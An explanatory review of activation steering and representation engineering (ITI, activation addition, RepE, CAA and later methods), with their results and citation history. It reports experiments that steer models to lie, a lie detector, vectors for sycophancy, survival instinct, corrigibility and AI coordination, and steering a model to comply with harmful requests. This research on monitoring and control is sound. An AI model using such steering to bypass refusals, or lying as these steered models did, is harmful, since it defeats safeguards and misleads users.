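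Zou and colleagues took their framing of representation engineering (RepE) from cognitive neuroscience. One school there, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking by connections between particular neurons. Another, named after John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability with the first school and modelled RepE on the second, so RepE's unit of study is the representation, meaning the pattern in a whole activation vector. They called this approach "top-down" transparency.

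Their evidence against a purely circuit-based account is that networks often keep working after researchers remove a layer. This suggests that computation is spread out, but a network with several redundant circuits would also survive losing a layer, so this evidence doesn't settle which unit of study is right. Their claim that the population view had "no analogue in machine learning" is also hard to reconcile with their related-work section, which cites studies from 2017 and 2018 that located concepts as directions in the activations of vision models.

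Neuroscience shapes how "Representation Engineering" (Zou et al., 2023) tests a direction. The paper checks whether the direction predicts the concept, whether strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it damages performance, and whether restoring it brings performance back. It compares the removal test to lesion studies of the brain.

### Reading: linear artificial tomography

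RepE has two parts, reading and control. Reading means finding where a model's activations represent a concept and using this to monitor the model. Zou and colleagues' basic method for reading is linear artificial tomography (LAT), a three-step procedure named after brain scanning.

The first step is to choose texts that bring out the concept. To study a concept such as happiness, the researcher wraps each text in a template that asks how much happiness it contains. To study what the paper calls a function, such as honesty, the researcher gives the model the same task twice, telling it once to be honest and once to be dishonest.

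In the second step, the researcher records activations. For a concept, the researcher usually records them at the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For a function, the researcher records them at each token of the response, because the model has to keep performing the function as it writes.

The third step fits a linear model. Zou and colleagues mostly subtract activations in pairs, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. They call this direction the "reading vector". To score a new text, they take the dot product of its activation with this vector. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

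For functions, they reverse the sign of every other difference before running PCA, and the earlier toy model shows why. Its two contrast pairs gave the differences (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, −1), with a mean of (1, 1, −1). Standard PCA first subtracts the mean, which leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The first component is then (1, −1, 0), which captures how the pairs differ from each other and nothing about the concept. If the second difference is reversed to (0, −2, 1), the mean becomes (1, −1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The first component is now (1, 1, −1), the difference-in-means direction.

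With two pairs, the PCA direction always matches the difference-in-means, unless the two differences cancel out. With more pairs, the two directions are close when the differences are similar across pairs, and less close when the pairs vary a lot in some unrelated respect. "Reading vector" and "mass mean shift" can therefore refer to nearly the same direction, computed in different ways.

Zou and colleagues also compared ways of fitting the linear model, using scenarios that were better or worse for the people in them. A logistic regression probe predicted the better scenario most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference between the means of the two classes did best overall. Li and colleagues had found the same ordering for truthfulness in a different model. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that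 a direction that classifies well can steer poorly.

Zou et al. describe linear artificial tomography (LAT) as unsupervised, meaning that it doesn't use labels. This is mostly fair for finding the direction, but PCA doesn't determine which end is "true" and which is "false". In the question-answering experiments, they used a small set of labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer. In the honesty experiment, the instructions act as labels, since the researchers know in which runs they told the model to be dishonest.

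### Control: vectors that depend on the input

The control half of RepE starts with something to apply, which Zou and colleagues call a controller, and an operation for applying it. They propose three controllers:

- The reading vector from LAT is the same for every input. They regard this as its weakness.
- A contrast vector is specific to the input. The model processes the same text under two opposite instructions, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the vector. If several layers are to change, the method recomputes the vector for each layer in turn, because a change at an early layer alters the later ones.
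- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains a small correction to the model's attention weights so that its activations move towards a target built from contrast vectors. After training, the correction merges into the model and costs nothing extra to run.

The simplest operation adds or subtracts the vector, which is the formula h′ = h + c·v again. Another removes the activation's component along v. A third, the piece-wise operation, adds v if the activation already leans towards it and subtracts v if it leans away:

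h′ = h + sign(h·v) · v

With v = (2, 0, −1), the activation (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with v, so the operation adds v and gives (3, 1, 0). The activation (−1, 1, 1) has a dot product of −3, so the operation subtracts v and gives (−3, 1, 2). This strengthens an activation's existing component along v, whether positive or negative, which adding the same vector to every activation can't do.

LoRRA changes weights, so it isn't activation steering as this reference uses the term. The contrast vector method does count as activation steering, but it computes a new vector for each text, while activation addition and ITI reuse one vector for every text. Of the methods discussed so far, PREADD is closest to the contrast vector method, but it applies a similar difference to the output scores.

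### The honesty experiment

Zou and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest model states what it believes, even if that belief is false.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" extracted an honesty vector by having a model complete true statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The vector distinguished the two conditions on new examples with over 90% accuracy. Adding it to a model's activations made the model state facts correctly even when prompted to lie. Subtracting it made a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain say that the highest mountain was in the United States.

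Zou and colleagues also built a lie detector that sums the scores over 20 middle layers at each token. It responded when a model, playing a student with a D−, told the teacher the grade was a B+. It also responded when the model only discussed whether a lie would raise suspicion, so it detected the topic of lying as well as lying itself. They report this as a complication and leave a fuller evaluation to later work.

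Like Li and colleagues, Zou and colleagues tested their methods on TruthfulQA, using its multiple-choice version. They tested reading first. When LAT picked the answer, the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, was right up to 69.8% of the time, against 29.9% under standard scoring, which picks the answer the model finds most probable. They took the gap as a sign of dishonesty. A milder explanation is that popular misconceptions are very common strings of words, and a model trained to predict text gives common strings a high probability. Zou and colleagues accept that the gap arises from models mimicking human falsehoods, so the disagreement is over whether to call that lying. Li and colleagues described a similar gap as one between "knowing" and "telling", with both words in quotation marks.

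For control, Zou and colleagues used the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They took the reading vectors from a general instruction dataset unrelated to TruthfulQA, so that no answers could leak in.

| Control method | Llama 2 chat, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
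| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The 18.1-point improvement that Zou and colleagues claim in their introduction comes from using the contrast vector on the larger model, which takes more than three times the normal computation for each answer. LoRRA gained over 11 points on both models with almost no extra computation. The two fixed vectors gained far less. On the 7B model, the reading vector added 3.1 points and the activation addition variant added 2.7. ITI's mass mean shift also raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy by 3.1 points, from 25.7% to 28.8%, in the experiment comparing directions. The base models and test procedures differ, so the match is partly coincidence, but in 2023 the three differently named methods of adding a fixed vector gave about the same modest benefit on this benchmark. The large gains came from the contrast vector and LoRRA, which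 are not part of ITI or activation addition.

The "ActAdd" row isn't quite activation addition, either. Zou and colleagues subtracted only the last-token activations of the two prompts, whereas Turner and colleagues subtract activations position by position. Zou and colleagues disclose this change and report that their variant outperformed the original, but a reader who sees only the table would attribute the score to Turner and colleagues' original method.

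"Representation Engineering" covers honesty, emotion, bias, memorised text and power-seeking, among other concepts. Its power-seeking experiment used LoRRA on models playing text-adventure games. Steering the 7B model away from immoral and power-seeking behaviour lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no loss of reward in the game. The experiment measured behaviour that alignment researchers had hoped steering would change, whereas the activation addition paper counted mentions of weddings.

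### Where the three methods differ

| Method | How researchers find the vector | Where they apply it | When it acts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Difference between two prompts | Residual stream, one layer | At the first few positions of the text | Control of topic, tone and other properties |
| ITI | Difference between mean activations on true and false answers, after probes choose the heads | 48 attention heads in LLaMA-7B | At every generated token | More truthful answers |
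| RepE, reading vector | First principal component of paired differences | Activations at chosen layers | Same shift for every input | Monitoring and control of many concepts |
| RepE, contrast vector | Difference between two instructions on the same input | Activations at chosen layers | New shift for every input | Control |
| RepE, LoRRA | Training towards a contrast-vector target | Attention weights | Always, once merged | Control |

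No two rows describe the same method when compared by source, place, positions and strength. The first three are similar, since each adds a fixed quantity that researchers obtained by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Turner and colleagues stress differences in data and optimization, because ITI needs labelled answers and trained probes, whereas activation addition needs only two prompts. The objection about optimization applies mainly to how ITI chooses its attention heads, because the mass mean shift is plain subtraction.

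### Priority, independence and the word "followed"

Which group released its work first depends on whether a forum post counts as a release. If it does, Turner's team was first by about a month. If only full-length preprints count, as under Dan H's rule, Li and colleagues were first by two months. Zou and colleagues came last either way. The order would be the same even if one group had learned something from another, so showing that they worked independently requires separate evidence.

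Turner and colleagues, who had the most to lose by saying so, wrote in their first preprint that ITI had "independently developed a similar method". Li and colleagues also had their own route to it, through the Othello study. A month would have been little time to read the forum post, probe every head of a model and test the result on three models and several benchmarks. Li and colleagues do cite the post, but their current text also mentions Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so they revised it after June and the citation is weak evidence of when they first read the post. Both groups thank the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, which shows that they had contacts in common but isn't evidence of borrowing.

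Li and colleagues claim to have evidence that a model can contain true information it doesn't output, and a minimally invasive way to close that gap. They don't claim to be the first to add vectors to a model's activations.

Turner and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in the October 2024 version of their paper that Zou and colleagues' work on RepE "followed" theirs. This is correct if "followed" means that it came later, and partly correct if it means that it grew out of their work. Zou and colleagues describe activation addition as the culmination of a series of blog posts and write that they are "building on this line of work", but they also include ITI, the Othello study, and earlier work on finding truth in activations in that line. They could have arrived at reading vectors from the work on truth alone, and their honesty experiment is closer to ITI's question than to anything in the forum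 post.

Turner and colleagues have also changed their account of how much ITI overlaps with activation addition. In the comparison table of their first preprint, ITI had its own row, for linear probes combined with differences in "truthy attention heads". In the ICLR submission, it shared a row with activation addition, under differences between prompt pairs. The earlier entry was more precise, since ITI averages over labelled answers.

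Each group had a reasonable case for its name. "Inference-time intervention" emphasized that the method required no training. "Activation engineering" likened the work to prompt engineering, as another way for users to control a model they hadn't built. "Representation engineering" was the only one of the three broad enough to cover both monitoring, since a researcher can read an activation without changing it, and LoRRA, which changes the weights. It also gave a single name to an area that included other researchers' existing methods. *Activation editing*, Li and colleagues' label for their family of methods, appears in Zou and colleagues' paper only for earlier work by others. By February 2025, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) was defining the approach by Zou and colleagues' two parts, reading and then control.

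## Contrastive activation addition at an NLP conference

In August 2024, Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, published contrastive activation addition (CAA) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading NLP conference. They measured, among other things, how readily a chatbot accepts being switched off, and the paper won two awards. This suggests that NLP reviewers accept work on steering even when it addresses the concerns of alignment researchers, although Turner and colleagues had cut back the talk of a model's goals and added tests of toxicity and sentiment as they revised the activation addition paper.

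### From a sycophancy vector to a method

Nina Panickssery began the work in summer 2023 in a training programme for alignment researchers, where her mentor was Evan Hubinger, later a co-author. Her first forum post on it, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, dealt with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. She used 5,000 pairs of texts from a dataset made by Anthropic. In each pair, a fictional person states a view and asks the model's opinion, and the two texts differ only in whether the answer agrees. She averaged the differences between the paired texts' activations at the last token and used the result to steer the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2.

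Adding the vector lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it raised the score. When Panickssery added the vector, the model said that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, and when she subtracted it, the model said you would be fine. She took this as a sign that flattering a user's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods have partly the same cause, and she hoped the approach would help people understand dishonesty in models.

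In August she repeated the experiment in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, using Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human feedback, and adding the vector at every newly generated token. Subtracting the vector sometimes introduced factual errors because it made the model more disagreeable in general.

### The formula

CAA turns this into a procedure for any behaviour that fits a two-way question. Each example is a question with answers A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. The model reads the question twice, followed by a different letter each time, and the researchers record the residual stream at the letter, at one chosen layer. With n examples, the vector is

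v = (1/n) · Σ [h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here h(q, a) is the activation at letter a after question q, while a⁺ and a⁻ are the letters of the answers with and without the behaviour. The team rescaled the vectors so that those for different behaviours had the same length. While the model replies, the method changes the activation at every position t after the user's prompt:

h′ₜ = hₜ + c·v

In the main tests, c is +1 or −1. Panickssery and colleagues chose the answer letter because Llama 2 Chat usually justifies whichever letter it is given. Everything before the letter is the same in both texts and neutral about the behaviour, so the difference should reflect the model's tendency to act one way or the other.

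Besides using more examples than activation addition, CAA compares texts at a single token and gets a single vector. Activation addition subtracts two phrases word by word. In CAA, the answer letters A and B also contribute to each difference, but their effect cancels out in the average if each letter marks the behaviour about equally often. Activation addition changes only the first few positions of the text, whereas CAA acts directly on every word the model writes. The paper acknowledges that this limits how strongly CAA can steer before the text deteriorates, and suggests steering at fewer, better-chosen positions.

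*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a paper on steering against sycophancy, describes CAA as formalizing activation addition. This fairly describes how the idea developed, but CAA is a separate method because it takes its vector from a different source and adds it at different positions. Like the mass mean shift in inference-time intervention, CAA uses a difference-in-means vector, but it adds the vector to the residual stream instead of selected attention heads.

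### Seven behaviours

Five of the seven behaviours the paper covers come from alignment research: sycophancy, corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change the system), coordination with other AI systems at the expense of human interests, survival instinct, and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). The other two are hallucination, or making things up, which was already a familiar NLP topic, and refusing requests, a standard concern for chatbot developers. One of the questions used to build the hallucination vector asks whether the Marauder's Map from *Harry Potter* played a role in the United States entering the First World War.

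The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, steered at layer 13. Each cell lists the scores with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added. In the multiple-choice test, the score is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers from 0 to 10. Each test used 50 questions that were not used to build the vector.

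| Behaviour | Example pairs | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 360 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
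| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The "survival instinct" label suggests the opposite of what it measures. GPT-4 had instructions to give 10 to an answer that expressed comfort with being switched off, and with the vector added, the model told a user to feel free to unplug it. A reader who sees only the table would probably conclude that the team had made the model resist being switched off.

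Subtracting the vector lowered multiple-choice scores for all seven behaviours, and adding it raised them for five. The open-ended test is harder because the team built the vectors entirely from A/B questions. Scores for five behaviours still changed in the expected order, myopic reward most strongly. The open-ended refusal score didn't change, although the multiple-choice score for refusal was more than twice as high with the vector added as with it subtracted. Sycophancy, the behaviour the project started with, stayed near the bottom of the scale even with the vector added.

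The team also tested a 13-billion-parameter model's general knowledge, using a version of the MMLU exam with two options per question. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Most vectors changed this by a few hundredths, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Developers would want to subtract these two vectors, so the abstract's claim that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities" is somewhat overstated. *Playing Devil's Advocate* also reports that CAA reduces the model's accuracy when the user is right.

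### The argument over baselines

Forum readers had been arguing about fine-tuning since the August post. Turner wrote there that the reduction in sycophancy seemed to go beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt replied that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would get rid of it.

The preprint came out in December 2023, and Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) announced it on the forums in January in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*. Turner, who wrote the post, said the method was better at changing sycophancy than fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (putting example answers in the prompt). He argued that fine-tuning on a question stops teaching the model anything once the model gives the wanted letter a probability close to 1, because the loss, −log p, is then close to 0. The activation difference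 between the two letters can still be large, so it can provide a useful vector.

Commenters found problems with both comparisons. Fine-tuning had already brought sycophancy close to zero on the open-ended test, so there was no room to show that steering reduced it further. Turner answered that he had predicted only that the benefits would add up, and offered to try a harder dataset. The prompting baseline looked weak too, since on the larger model the examples meant to discourage sycophancy had increased it. One critic suggested simply telling the model not to be sycophantic. A member of the team accepted the criticism and added that keeping the same system prompt throughout had been another oversight. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message.)

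In the published paper, the team compared CAA with system prompts written for each behaviour. The abstract no longer claims that CAA outperforms the alternatives. It calls the method "effective over and on top of" fine-tuning and system prompts. The critics had asked for this change, though conference reviewers may have asked for it too.

The published fine-tuning results support a still more modest claim. These are the open-ended scores when the aim was to increase each behaviour:

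| Behaviour | Vector alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone beat the vector alone on five behaviours, and adding the vector to a fine-tuned model helped on three. The vector beat fine-tuning most clearly on sycophancy, but there the fine-tuning had barely worked, since the model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions. The team acknowledges that it didn't optimize the fine-tuning, and that better settings would probably shrink CAA's advantage. On myopic reward, though, the vector undid the training. Fine-tuning against the behaviour lowered the score to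 0.92, and adding the vector raised it to 6.00.

### Which words survived

Every version uses the term "steering vector". "Contrastive activation addition" replaced "activation steering", which was in the titles of both 2023 posts, and the new name ties the method to Turner's earlier one. In May 2023, Turner's team claimed to be the first to steer a language model this way without optimization. The claim in the January announcement was only to be the first to control a model along these particular directions.

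The published paper kept most of the alignment vocabulary. Its main tables include corrigibility, survival instinct and AI coordination, and its discussion presents CAA as a contribution to AI systems that are "controllable and aligned with human values". The team also proposes using CAA for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or changes that make a model misbehave. If a small amount of steering brings out a bad behaviour, the behaviour may also appear in ordinary use. An appendix describes sycophancy as a model wrongly generalizing its training objective into "sounding good to the user" instead of reflecting its "internal world model", nearly the same terms Panickssery had used in August 2023.

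Two alignment themes did become less prominent. The January announcement reported results for a power-seeking vector, but power-seeking is not among the seven published behaviours. Honesty was central to the first post, but its TruthfulQA experiment moved to an appendix. Subtracting the sycophancy vector improved TruthfulQA scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, and adding it lowered them by 0.03 to 0.05. The team calls the effect small and says it needs more investigation, which seems like a reason to make the experiment less prominent for any audience.

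The preprint abstract describes CAA as "an innovative method". The abstract in the ACL proceedings is the same except that it omits "innovative", the kind of novelty claim that jsteinhardt had objected to in the forum thread.

### NLP work in the references

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" makes little use of earlier NLP work on controlling text. Its 28 references include Subramani and colleagues' steering vectors, but not the Plug and Play Language Model, CTRL or Zhang and colleagues' survey. It does cite Ziegler and colleagues, most likely as a source on training with human feedback, though the survey counts their reinforcement learning from human preferences as controllable text generation. It does not cite FUDGE or PREADD either, so it has none of the decoding baselines that Turner and colleagues used for activation addition, and it has no test of sentiment, topic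 or toxicity. The tests it shares with other researchers are MMLU and TruthfulQA.

The paper even leaves out an experiment that would have suited an NLP audience. According to the January announcement, co-author Meg Tong had found a vector that reduced discriminatory answers on BBQ, an existing test of social bias.

### Two awards

The ACL record lists Rimsky as first author and includes an Outstanding Paper Award and a Senior Area Chair Award for Ethics, Bias, and Fairness. Under ACL's awards policy, Outstanding Papers make up 1.5% to 2.5% of accepted papers. The senior area chairs for each subject area, or track, jointly choose at most one paper for their award. The policy describes award-worthy work as fascinating, controversial, surprising, impressive or potentially field-changing, and doesn't mention established tasks or baselines.

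Authors could get a steering paper into an NLP conference, and win one of its higher honours, without removing alignment concerns or comparing the work with controllable text generation. This is strong evidence that NLP reviewers do not insist on either, since a single counterexample is enough.

CAA's reception is much weaker evidence of how reviewers usually react. Proceedings contain only accepted papers, so they omit any steering papers that reviewers rejected for their framing. The second award implies that CAA went through the Ethics, Bias, and Fairness track, where reviewers expect papers about harmful behaviour. Reviewers of text generation might well have asked for a comparison with FUDGE. Comparing CAA with activation addition doesn't isolate the effect of framing either, because Turner's team submitted activation addition to general machine-learning conferences, and CAA used a newer,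 better-known model and more systematic tests.

Publicity may also have helped. In 2024, ACL's executive committee voted to create extra awards for papers that stay anonymous throughout reviewing, to make up for their "publicity deficit". CAA had been public since December 2023, and its forum announcement had drawn a long discussion.

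## How later papers cite the same work

By 2025, the methods of 2023 had become background, which authors cover in a paragraph or two before they describe their own work. Many newcomers probably learn the field's vocabulary from paragraphs like these and not from the original papers. Six texts from 2025 and 2026 show how names and credit shift along the way, although six are too few to show how common any one habit is:

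- Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested whether steering vectors still work on text unlike the examples they came from.
- Joschka Braun, in his master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked why vectors steer some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all.
- Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, steered models towards calling an outside tool when a request needs one.
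- Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, steered individual numbers within an activation instead of the whole vector.
- Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, computed and added the vector in a larger, randomly generated space.
- Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, built a vector from records of a stronger model's successes and failures at computer tasks.

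### Synonym, framework or label

Braun introduces activation engineering, citing Turner and colleagues, and says it is "also called Representation Engineering", citing Zou and colleagues. He defines this joint field as one "focused on controlling model outputs". Treating the names as synonyms does no harm in his thesis, because he studies CAA vectors, which fall under either name. But Zou and colleagues' programme also includes reading activations to monitor a model, and LoRRA, which changes weights. A reader who took the names as exact synonyms would expect neither. Braun's background chapter is closer to Zou and colleagues, because it says the field aims to understand how models represent features as well as to control them.

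Du and colleagues treat representation engineering as the framework that "systematizes" the study of concepts in activations through reading and control, and they place ITI, activation addition and CAA within it. This is a reasonable way to sort the ideas, but readers could easily mistake it for the order in which they appeared. ITI and activation addition both came out before Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering.

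Wang and colleagues use both names for a single method. Their title calls it "representation engineering", while ASA stands for "Activation Steering Adapter". The method starts with a difference-in-means vector, v_global, the mean activation on requests that need a tool minus the mean on requests that don't. It has a similar vector v_d for each of four domains (mathematics, code, search and translation) and a small classifier that picks the domain. A probe then estimates the probability p that a tool call is appropriate, and the method changes the activation once, at the last token of the prompt:

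h′ = h + g·α·(v_d + β·v_global)

The vectors have length 1, α sets the overall strength, and β sets the weight of the global vector. The gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.6, the method adds the vectors at p = 0.8, subtracts them at p = 0.3, and makes no change at p = 0.5.

The representation engineering label fits ASA better than it fits plain vector addition, because ASA reads the activation before changing it. Its gate resembles Zou and colleagues' piece-wise operation, which also adds or subtracts depending on the activation. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method made false tool calls on 5% of the requests that needed no tool, compared with 50% without the gate.

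Other authors treat different names as synonyms or use a name more narrowly. Feng and colleagues write that activation steering is "also known as activation editing", which is Li and colleagues' label for their family of methods. Hao and colleagues describe activation engineering as "a method" introduced by Turner and colleagues, who had coined the term as an umbrella name. Hao and colleagues call the class of methods "contrastive activation engineering".

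### One work, several references

Later reference lists combine the activation addition paper's two titles, its several dates and Panickssery's two surnames in different ways:

| Reference list | Activation addition | CAA's first author |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | New title, October 2024 | Panickssery |
| Wang and colleagues | Old title, 2024 | CAA not cited |
| Pham and colleagues | New title, 2023 (twice) | Rimsky (twice) |
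| Du and colleagues | New title, 2023 | Rimsky |

Only Hao and colleagues' entry for activation addition gives a title and date from the same version of the paper. The other entries mix versions, which does little harm because readers can find the paper by searching for either title. The dates can still make a sentence read oddly, as when Hao and colleagues write that their class of techniques emerged in 2023 and cite "Turner et al., 2024" as the source.

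The change of surname is more likely to mislead. Du and colleagues list CAA under Rimsky, but their entry for Arditi and others' paper on refusal gives the same person's surname as Panickssery, so a newcomer would take them for two researchers.

Pham and colleagues list 54 numbered references, and four works appear twice. The two entries for activation addition are identical, as are the two for CAA. ITI has one entry for the 2023 conference paper and another dated 2024, and *Representation Engineering* has one dated 2023 and one dated 2025. The later years probably come from revisions of the preprints. In the text, Pham and colleagues cite one of the *Representation Engineering* entries for steering towards harmlessness and the other as evidence that concepts correspond to directions. A reader who doesn't check the list would count these as two papers and overestimate how many groups have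 worked on the subject, but the duplication doesn't misrepresent any group's findings.

The extra ITI entry does more harm. Pham and colleagues cite CAA and activation addition for the "early appearance" of activation steering, and ITI for its later use as a baseline on tasks including truthfulness. This presents ITI as a later application, although its preprint is the earliest of the three. The error is easy to miss because the ITI entry they cite is dated 2024.

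### Who gets credit for the first steering vector

Pham et al., Du et al., Wang et al. and Hao et al. all use the term "steering vector", but none cites the 2022 paper by Subramani et al. that introduced it. None cites the Plug and Play Language Model paper either.

Later authors place the beginning of activation steering in 2023 or after, but they disagree about which work started it. Pham and colleagues cite CAA and activation addition. Hao and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues. Feng and colleagues call ITI "pioneering", which is fair if only full-length preprints count. Wang and colleagues cite both Zou and Turner for the finding that researchers can detect and inject concepts along directions.

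Du and colleagues cite only CAA for the general formula of adding a scaled vector to an activation. The citation correctly identifies the version they used, since their baseline adapts CAA. It would be wrong if they meant to credit CAA with originating the formula, because the other 2023 methods came earlier.

Hao and colleagues write that contrastive activation engineering "emerged from AI safety literature". The case for this is good for vectors made by subtracting a language model's activations on two prompts, but much weaker for the broader idea of controlling a model through its internal state. That idea came to language models through controllable text generation. Their 19 references include nothing from that field, and they also omit ITI and *Representation Engineering*.

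Braun cites the Plug and Play Language Model and notes that it works "by modifying hidden states during inference", but he lists it with techniques that change how a model picks its next token. He then introduces activation engineering as something that builds on all of these approaches. Zhang and colleagues' survey had classified the Plug and Play Language Model in much the same way.

Citations for difference-in-means vary, even within one paper. When Pham and colleagues define it, they cite Arditi and colleagues on refusal, Turner and colleagues, and a paper on reasoning models. When they use it in their own method, they cite CAA and the refusal paper. They don't cite ITI in either place, although its "mass mean shift" is the same subtraction. Wang and colleagues calculate a difference-in-means vector without citing anyone for it. None of this is exactly wrong, because subtracting one average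 from another is so simple that a citation can only point to an example.

Two other citations are substantive errors. Pham and colleagues describe techniques that directly manipulate a model's activations and give three examples concerned with harmlessness. One is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022), which uses one model to write test questions that draw harmful answers out of another. This method finds bad behaviour through the input and involves no steering.

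Du and colleagues describe ITI as a way to "probe truth-related representations". This covers only how the method chooses its attention heads and omits the intervention it is named for.

### One name, several methods

"ActAdd" now refers to several procedures besides Turner and colleagues' own and the last-token variant that Zou and colleagues tested.

Hao and colleagues use "ActAdd" for a vector made from one pair of descriptions. For power-seeking, the pair is "Strategize to maximize control over decision-making processes" and "Actively defer authority to humans to avoid centralized influence". The only formula they give subtracts last-token activations, as CAA does, so their ActAdd appears to be CAA with a single example. These vectors did badly on multiple-choice questions about behaviour and damaged the model's text faster than vectors averaged over many examples. The results are useful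 evidence for averaging, but weaker evidence about Turner and colleagues' method, which would have produced a different vector at each position.

Pham and colleagues use "ActAdd" for the operation of adding a vector to activations, however the vector was derived. In one experiment, they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comply with harmful requests. ActAdd succeeded on 94% of requests with a difference-in-means vector and on 89% with a vector from linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference for how widely the activations spread in each direction. They contrast ActAdd with directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along the vector. Their usage is consistent and fits the literal meaning of "activation addition". But the method they cite, from Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts, whereas Pham and colleagues' standard setup for this task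 extracts its vector from 256.

Feng and colleagues treated ITI similarly. In a preliminary test, they steered Llama 2 Chat on yes-or-no reading questions. They describe intervening on one attention head, the seventh in layer 27. ITI raised accuracy from 70.52% to 71.56%, while changing one of the 128 numbers in the head's output raised it to 74.53%. The comparison supports their argument that a head mixes useful and harmful numbers, but it is weak evidence about ITI as Li and colleagues published it, which shifted 48 heads and aimed at truthful answers.

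"Task vector" also has two meanings, and readers can tell which is meant only from the citation. Ilharco and colleagues use it for a difference between weights, but in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) it means an activation that a model forms from the worked examples in its prompt. Braun cites Hendel and colleagues' paper among demonstrations of steering, and Du and colleagues cite it among vector-based studies of representations.

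Feng and colleagues handled a similar naming clash better. They call one column of a weight matrix an "atomic unit". An earlier method had used "atom" for a unit in a sparse autoencoder, so they explain the difference in their related-work section.

### Names introduced in 2025 and 2026

New names appear quickly, and each usually refers to one group's method. The table compares six of them with CAA, which adds a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. The entries for angular steering, a 2025 method by Vu and Nguyen, are based on Pham and colleagues' description.

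| Name | Source of the vector | Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation engineering | As in CAA | As in CAA | A name for a class of methods |
| Angular steering | Difference-in-means | Rotates the activation | Control of behaviour |
| HiDRA (Pham and colleagues) | Difference-in-means in a larger space | Adds the vector there, then maps back | Compliance with harmful requests, truthfulness, CAA's behaviours |
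| AUSteer (Feng and colleagues) | Counts of which numbers differ consistently between paired examples | Multiplies up to 100 chosen numbers | Accuracy on reasoning and other tasks |
| ASA (Wang and colleagues) | Difference-in-means, overall and by domain | Adds, subtracts or does nothing | Correct use of tools |
| REVEAL (Du and colleagues) | Successful runs minus failed runs | Adds the vector once before each response | Better results on agent tasks |

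Contrastive activation engineering is the only name that comes with no change to the method. The formula Hao and colleagues give for the whole class is the same as the one for contrastive activation addition (CAA).

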